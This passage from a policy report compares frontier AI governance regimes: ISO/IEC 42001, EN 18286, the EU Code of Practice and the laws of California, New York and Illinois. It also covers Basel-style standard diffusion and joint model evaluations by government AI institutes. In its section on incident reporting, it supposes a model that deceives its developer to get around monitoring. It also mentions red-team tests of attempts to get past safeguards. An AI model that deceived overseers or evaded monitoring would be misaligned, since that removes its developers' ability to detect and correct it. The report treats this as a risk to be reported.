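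- Scope (Clause 4): work out whom its AI affects and what they expect, then state which products, teams and activities the management system covers.
- Leadership (Clause 5): have top management adopt a policy on AI and give named people responsibility for it.
- Risk assessment (Clause 6): set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, then estimate how likely and how serious each risk is.
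- Impact assessment (Clause 6): consider what each AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.
- Controls (Clause 6 and the annex): choose measures against the risks, compare them with the 38 controls in the annex, and justify in writing each control it adopts or leaves out. Managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
- Support and operation (Clauses 7 and 8): employ competent staff, keep records, carry out the plan, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and before significant changes.
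- Internal audit (Clause 9): monitor results, audit itself, and have top management review what the audits find.
- Improvement (Clause 10): correct any failure to meet the requirements and look for its cause.

The impact assessment matters most for frontier safety. The standard requires a company to consider harm to society separately and to take the results into account when it assesses its risks. Otherwise, a company that thinks only about its own objectives might give a low score to a misuse that harms strangers but not the company.

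The controls are general and include a way for staff to report concerns, documented tests, event logs and a plan for telling users about incidents. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes them as a framework and checklist and notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Danny Manimbo, who leads the AI certification practice at the American audit firm Schellman, similarly explains in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate what an AI system produces or prescribe technical methods.

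Two companion standards add detail. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessments, such as when to do one and what to record. It contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that audit and certify management systems, so that these bodies are competent and consistent. Neither standard includes methods for testing a model for dangerous abilities.

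### What the developers' certificates cover

An organisation that wants a certificate first decides which AI systems to include and whether it counts as their producer, provider or user. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, in which the auditor reviews the documents and then checks whether the management system works in practice. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Vaidya adds that auditors pay special attention to new AI systems in these yearly audits, and that a serious incident can lead to an extra audit.

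Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. The certifier, Schellman (2024), says it was the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditor, accredited for this standard. By contrast, the audit firm Linford & Company tells clients in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that the certificates it issues under the standard are not yet accredited.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page and Google Cloud also report certificates, as does Microsoft, which sells access to models from several developers. The companies describe their scope quite differently:

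| Company | Stated scope | What the wording leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, with OpenAI as both producer and provider | Whether it includes models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Whether it includes the teams that train the Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | How far it covers the work of the outside developers whose models Microsoft offers |
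| Anthropic | "Our AI management system"; the announcement gives no further scope | Which products, models and teams it includes |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest, since it names models and includes OpenAI's role in making them. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows what its security and privacy audits cover for each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic mentions its certificate in a help article about commercial products, which suggests that the certificate covers those products, but the article does not state the scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public registry entry, describes the standard but not the certificate's scope. Anthropic makes the certificate available through its online trust centre.

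A company can specify which models its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* describes a certificate for the management of one family of language models, IBM's Granite. Other developers use the standard without claiming a certificate. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites ISO/IEC 42001 as a reference, but that does not mean an auditor has checked the company against it.

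A foreign regulator would need to read a certificate's scope before relying on the certificate, because it may not cover the team that tests the developer's next model.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose that a certified developer is about to release a new frontier model, and that its certificate covers the team responsible. The developer gives novices a set of laboratory tasks related to making a biological weapon. Without the model, 10 per cent of them complete the tasks. With it, 30 per cent do, an increase of 20 percentage points. The release of a new model would normally count as a significant change, so the standard obliges the developer to act before it goes ahead:

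1. It must assess what the model could do to people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and write down the result.
2. It must estimate the risk and compare it with the criteria it set earlier.
3. If the risk is unacceptable under those criteria, it must choose a response. It could add safeguards, limit who can use the model, retrain it or cancel the release.
4. It must have the responsible managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.
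5. It must check that the response works. If somebody broke the developer's own rules along the way, it must correct the problem and look for the cause.

However, the developer chooses the criteria. If it had set the limit at an increase of 15 points, it would have to do something about the model. If it had set the limit at 25, it could record the risk as acceptable and release the model unchanged. The standard allows both limits, so two certified developers could get the same test result and respond in opposite ways.

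The developer also chooses the test. The standard calls for documented testing methods and criteria but does not mention biological weapons. An auditor might well question a frontier developer that had never considered them, because this kind of misuse is easy to foresee. But the standard does not require a particular trial, so a developer that used a short questionnaire instead could argue that it had assessed the risk.

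A developer that exceeds its own risk limit may still be able to release the model if the right managers formally accept the remaining risk. The standard does not require the developer to warn a government, but it calls for the developer to identify what the law requires it to report and to plan how it will tell users about incidents.

An auditor could still catch some serious failures. If the developer's limit was 15 points and a product manager released the model without telling anyone, the auditor could report that the developer had not followed its own process. The certifier could suspend the certificate if the developer did not fix this, though the model would stay on sale. A court or regulator could also use the records to see who had accepted the risk and what they knew at the time. That has some value, but much less than a rule against releasing the model.

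ISO/IEC 42001 could do more if a government specified the missing threshold and test in a law or procurement contract. An audit against the standard could then help show whether the developer had built them into its decisions.

### Why the EU wrote its own standard

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. Article 17 lists what it must include, such as procedures for design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, wrote EN 18286:2026 to turn that list into requirements a company can follow and an assessor can check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act and says it applies to every sector.

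The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A provider that follows it is now presumed to comply with Article 17. The presumption does not cover the Act's separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

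The European Commission considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed and would have been the simpler choice. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it explained that the two systems had "foundational differences" in their concepts of risk and their purposes. It ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office had pointed out the poor fit as early as May 2024.

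ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means any good or bad effect on the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company's recruitment software rejects qualified disabled applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must consider the harm to them, but it sets its own criteria for how much harm is acceptable. Under the Act, its quality management system has to serve legal requirements that the company did not choose.

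A developer can show the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to customers in Tokyo, São Paulo and Berlin, but because of the Commission's decision, it brings no presumption of compliance with the Act in the EU. The Commission's reasoning would fit the exception in the WTO's TBT Agreement that lets members depart from an international standard if it is inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim.

A frontier developer needs a quality management system under Article 17 of the EU AI Act only if it also provides a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's request for standards from CEN and CENELEC, revised in 2025, covers only high-risk systems. No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models. The Act provides for such standards and lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until they exist.

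If the European Commission were to request a standard for frontier models, it would probably review the result against the checklist it uses for the high-risk standards. The Commission says the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. Reproducibility is hard to achieve in capability evaluations because evaluators elicit a model's capabilities in different ways.

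### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Critics of the European process object that private committees are writing rules with legal effect. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. An engineer on a committee may know how to measure an error rate, but deciding how much worse a system is allowed to perform for one ethnic group than for another is a question of law and politics.

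Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the joint committee that drafts the AI standards. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together about 55 per cent (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. Civil society accounted for 9 per cent of the committee.

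The Commission's reply, however, cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the campaigners grouped consultants with companies, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. People who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness may also differ from those who don't.

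Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the committee does not publish its members' employers. The Commission says even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. The campaigners wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, require consultants to name their clients and make the minutes public.

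Those seeking the standards bodies' preparatory documents based their case on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The European Commission replied that the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

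That argument is stronger for draft text, which the standards bodies eventually sell, than for a list of employers. Publishing the list would do them little harm and would let anyone check which count of the membership was right.

The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are their main users. Small companies and consumers have some influence too. A small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

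In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards, only for endorsing or rejecting them. A year later it emphasized its own supervision more. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers without votes. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the requirements' level of detail. The European Parliament and the member states can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

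The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its reviews were meaningful. But Anjinho partly supported the campaigners by encouraging the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and she published a request to that effect two days later.

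Wider participation can conflict with speed. In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target. A smaller group may write faster, but it favors people whose employers can pay them to attend regularly.

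In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the EU's standards system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines and strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. It would add transparency requirements and free access to standards made under EU law. It would also clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", which it adopts itself. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

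For frontier AI, the most important change may be a proposal to use more technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies. This could let the EU draw on test methods from government AI institutes, in the kind of partnership Roberts and Ziosi recommend. It might equally bring in documents from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, so the proposal's safeguards matter a lot.

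Industry influence will probably be a harder problem for frontier models than for recruitment software, because many of the people who have tested frontier models work for the few companies that a standard would bind. Without them, a committee could write tests that don't work. But if they also set the thresholds, they would be deciding how much risk the public must accept from their employers' products. It would be safer for legislators or regulators to set the thresholds and for the committee to specify how to measure against them.

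### Could a common label do better?

*Position*, the 2026 paper arguing for shared technical protocols, starts from the idea that laws should define what is acceptable and standards how to demonstrate it. Its main precedent is ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security, which helped companies put the EU's data protection law into practice. The paper proposes "nutrition labels" for AI, files in a common format that software can read and compare. Each label would report a system's bias, energy use and data origins.

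The paper acknowledges that ISO/IEC 27001 is a limited precedent because it governs how a company works, whereas a label has to describe how a model behaves, and a model can behave differently on prompts that nobody tried during certification. The EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 points to another difficulty, which is that a government cannot use an international standard to carry out a law that rests on a different idea of what counts as a risk.

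The proposed label also has no entry for loss of human control or for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the hazards that set frontier models apart. A regulator could learn from it how much electricity a model used in a standard test, but not whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen. Some optional entries on data would be useful, such as how the developer checked its training data for deliberate tampering.

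The format seems worth borrowing. Because no single definition of fairness suits every case, *Position* asks developers to state which measure they used and its limits. A label for capability evaluations could do the same, and also record the model version, the test, who the testers were, what tools they used and how long they spent on elicitation. Two governments with different thresholds could then use the same record to judge whether the test was strong enough for their own purposes. The label would have to leave out sensitive prompts and answers.

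The paper also suggests a way to spread such labels without a treaty. Software companies now often supply a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their products, after a US executive order and government purchasing rules created demand for it. Governments that buy frontier models could ask for evaluation records in the same way. These records would be harder to check, though, because somebody has to run a capability evaluation again to verify its result, whereas a buyer can check a component list by scanning the software.

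## How have frontier safety rules moved between jurisdictions so far?

Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company could weaken or drop its policy at any time. By July 2026 the EU, California, New York and Illinois had made such a framework part of their rules for frontier models, although no treaty required them to.

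### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later reached 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The first signatories included American, Korean, French, Canadian and Emirati companies, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai.

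*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments contain no penalties and no duty to report incidents to a regulator.

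In Seoul, twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The EU and American rules adopted since then still let each developer choose its own capability thresholds, so governments have adopted the companies' practice without agreeing on shared thresholds.

Companies kept their promises unevenly. CSIS cites a tracker in which Anthropic scored a B– for following the Seoul commitments and every other leading developer scored a C or worse. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai).

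### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, but it gives few details about how. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides those details. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter, which the nonprofit has put online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps the basic structure of the Seoul commitments and adds much more detail:

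- The developer must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.
- It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability.
- It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria, and it must justify those criteria.
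- It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. A detailed report on each model is normally due by the time of release.
- It must reassess the framework at least once a year.

The experts who led the drafting hoped the chapter would be "a starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might shape what governments elsewhere expect. OpenAI and Anthropic committed to signing, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*.

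### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from using a model inside the company. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

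In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The law's main change was to require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still change the framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

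New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Legislators replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

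Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The engrossed version of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. It adds an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

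These laws may not survive in their present form. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the California and New York laws could conflict with this policy.

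### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which a decree sets at 10²⁶ operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to prepare for safety incidents. The duties resemble those in the Code and SB 53, but developers report the results mainly to the science ministry rather than to the public.

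In China, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and updated it in 2025. It gives the whole industry guidance on risks, including loss of control, but does not require each developer to publish its own thresholds. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary risk management framework for frontier developers that is closer to the Western model.

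### One developer's framework under three sets of rules

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document that can go further than the law. The table compares Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework with the three sets of rules.

| | Anthropic's summary | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | SB 53 | Can one document serve all three? |
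|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Severe risks, with no fixed list | The same main risks, plus harmful manipulation and any other systemic risks the developer finds | Help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, loss of control | Mostly, but the EU also requires manipulation |
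| Thresholds | Capability tiers | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Thresholds of the developer's choice | Yes, if it meets the Code's requirements |
| Evaluation | Tests against the tiers | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, during training | State-of-the-art tests, with detailed results for the AI Office | Assessments under the framework, with public summaries | Yes for the method, but each model needs separate reports |
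| Security | Protection of model weights | Controls for unreleased weights | A stated goal naming the attackers to resist, and listed measures | Practices to secure unreleased weights | Yes, with sensitive details removed from the public copy |
| Incident reporting | A process for responding to incidents | No duty to report to a regulator | Reports to the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Reports to California within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No: the triggers, deadlines and recipients differ |

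A developer could write one full framework to the Code's requirements, give it to the AI Office and publish a redacted copy for California. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, if the developer explains them and keeps the original for five years. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where systemic risk makes one necessary. A public document written only for the EU might therefore contain too little for California, and the AI Office might find a framework written only for California too vague.

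The rules for reporting incidents conflict more. Suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights but nobody is hurt. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists the theft of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, so the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. California counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the developer doesn't have to report it there.

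Suppose a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring. It does no damage, but its behaviour shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. California requires the developer to report this within 15 days. The Code's deadlines may not apply, because they cover disrupted infrastructure, security breaches, deaths and other serious harm. A developer can obey both sets of rules by reporting each event only where required, but each regulator would then miss warnings that the other receives.

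Deadlines for reporting incidents differ even among the American states. California gives developers 15 days. The engrossed Illinois bill gives them 72 hours once they reasonably believe an incident has happened, although CSIS groups Illinois with California.

The rules also cover different models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the higher threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about 15 between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. Anthropic nevertheless treats SB 53 as applying to it, which suggests that public estimates miss some models.

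### Clauses that let outside standards in

All three texts refer to standards from elsewhere, though none simply adopts them. The Seoul signatories promised to "take into account" international standards. Under the Code, developers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, and they must report how far their security measures match such standards. They must also consider risk information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the Network, a group of government AI institutes.

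SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer only has to describe its approach, so it could probably meet this requirement while adopting very few of them. But it must also comply with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. An international standard can therefore gain legal force in California even though no Californian official has chosen it.

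SB 53 also allows something like a finding of equivalence. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and if it breaks those rules, it violates SB 53. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that choose this option.

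California's clause covers only incident reporting and excludes foreign rules. The "Interoperability" section of the engrossed Illinois bill is broader. Following designated federal rules can count as compliance with the whole Act, provided those rules match the state's on incident reporting and independent audits. The bill doesn't accept European rules either.

As introduced, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model. A developer with a similar protocol could have met these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for the EU's code of practice. It could also have complied with the bill by following another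 state's substantially similar framework.

That bill comes closer than any of the other texts to recognising a foreign regime for frontier AI. Its weakness was that a developer would have gained protection in Illinois by agreeing to the EU's requirements, whether or not the AI Office had found that it met them. A safer clause would make protection depend on the AI Office's findings, or at least end it if the Office found a serious breach.

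### Market pull, copying and company practice

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad because of the size of the EU's market. A company that wants to sell there may follow EU rules everywhere because making separate versions of its product would cost more. It then has a reason to ask its home government for the same rules, so that its domestic rivals face the same costs.

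*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, describes two ways EU AI rules could spread abroad. Companies could change their products worldwide, and other governments could copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought both were likely for parts of the planned AI Act. Companies have more reason to keep a single version of a product when separate versions would have to be developed differently from an early stage. A developer is very unlikely to train a second frontier model for Europe, but it could easily add an output filter there or release the model there later.

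Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the practice of publishing them did not come from the EU. The EU may still have influenced what frameworks contain. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an outline for a safety framework that marks which parts come from the Code. Anthropic's use of one compliance document for several regulators also fits Bradford's account, though the company presented it mainly as a response to California. Meta is a counterexample because it has a framework despite refusing to sign the Code.

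Legislative copying explains the New York and Illinois laws much better. Their shared wording with California's SB 53 is direct evidence of it, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) also says that SB 53 inspired both laws. Market size may have strengthened the effect. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate the same models in these states as in the rest of the country.

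CSIS offers another explanation for why European and US rules are similar, arguing that they evolved together because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on many of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a group drafting the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead work on the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report that California based SB 53 on. The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

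Shared experts seem a more plausible explanation than a pure Brussels effect, but they cannot fully explain the spread. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing company practice became law. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluations. The rules that have crossed borders so far largely require what leading developers already did or had promised to do. A rule that forced them to delay a profitable model might meet far more resistance.

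The EU's rules could still spread further because of cost. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues that developers will use European evidence elsewhere if that costs less than preparing a separate package for each country. The AI Office could encourage this by setting a common format for evaluation summaries. Christoph expects the strongest effect in countries that import AI. Countries with their own AI industries may prefer local tests, even if they cost more, to build their own expertise.

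### How the Basel banking standards spread

Bank regulators have written non-binding international rules into national law for decades. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 1974, issues standards without legal force. Its 1988 accord set minimum bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Ordinary business loans counted in full and home mortgages at half their value, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for €100 million in business loans but €4 million for the same amount in mortgages.

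More than 100 countries eventually adopted a version of the 1988 Basel capital rules for banks, although only 12 had sat on the committee that wrote them. Market power helped at the start. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules, which put pressure on countries whose banks wanted to do business in New York and London. The EU and California could similarly agree on what a frontier safety framework must contain and leave other jurisdictions to follow.

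Since 2012 the Basel Committee has also checked how faithfully its members write the standards into law. Reviewers from other members compare a country's rules with the international text and publish a grade. In December 2014 they found the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Peer review can't force a powerful member to change its rules, and the EU has kept some of the departures that the reviewers criticised, such as lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses. Both the EU and the United States also missed the committee's January 2023 deadline for its latest reforms.

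Banks following the same rules could also measure risk differently, because large banks could use their own models to estimate it. In 2013 the committee reported that major banks' assessments of the same hypothetical loans differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points either side of a 10 per cent benchmark. Frontier developers that adopt the same capability threshold could also get different results when they test against it, and governments could check for this by having several teams test the same model.

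Basel worked partly because the Basel Committee gave regulators a number to put into law and its members were supervisors with power over banks. Frontier AI lacks both, since the Seoul signatories were the companies themselves and the commitments let them set their own thresholds. No body yet grades how closely the rules in the EU, South Korea and the American states match each other or the Seoul commitments. A group of regulators could start doing so without a treaty, beginning with a simple requirement such as when a developer must report an incident.

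### What EU enforcement adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, it can demand information, obtain access to models and order their recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

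The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties under the Act. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then, but thinks it now expects developers to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

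The European Commission is also explaining how to apply the Code. Its October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, gives developers a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk among their managers and internal auditors. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. A foreign regulator could adopt such a checklist without adopting the AI Act.

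The evidence the AI Office collects will be harder to share. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter urged the Office to use its "unique information" to work more closely with other governments. But the Act requires the Office to keep developers' confidential information secret, and the Commission may share it with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, officials in California or Seoul would have to ask the developer for the same test results.

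## Can one institute's evaluation of a frontier model count in another country?

Even if the AI Office found a lawful way to send its test results to South Korea, officials there would still need to know whether their own testers would have got the same scores. When government institutes have tested the same model on the same tasks, their results have sometimes differed by a few percentage points and once by more than 30.

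The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has worked on this problem since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, but not China. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members compare methods but do not approve models. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the Network warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release.

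### Three joint exercises and a test by two countries

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual knowledge test | 14 in the multilingual test | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for hacking | Harmful requests about crime, privacy and copyright; attempts to get past safeguards; hacking | Ten for harmful requests; English, Japanese and Korean for hacking | Singapore; the United Kingdom for hacking |
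| Third, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive data, hacking | Nine for fraud and data leaks | Singapore; the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia for hacking |
| South Korea and Singapore, January 2026 | Three unnamed models | 11 routine tasks involving sensitive data | No comparison of languages | Each country separately |

The first exercise used easy public tests because its purpose was to compare procedures. On the mathematics test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the British institute at 94.8 and the American one at 96.4. The three teams exchanged code and transcripts, and traced the differences in their scores to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how long an answer they allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, according to Singapore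 AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The gap on the reading test, by contrast, arose because the teams prompted the model differently, not because any of them had made a mistake. The American team refined its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. The British team gave only basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples to basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5.

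In the second exercise, Singapore put the harmful requests to both models, and reviewers from other members judged the answers in their own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Reviewers also disagreed with each other. When a model repeated a password that the user had already typed, the reviewer of the Chinese answers counted it as a successful attack and the reviewer of the English answers did not.

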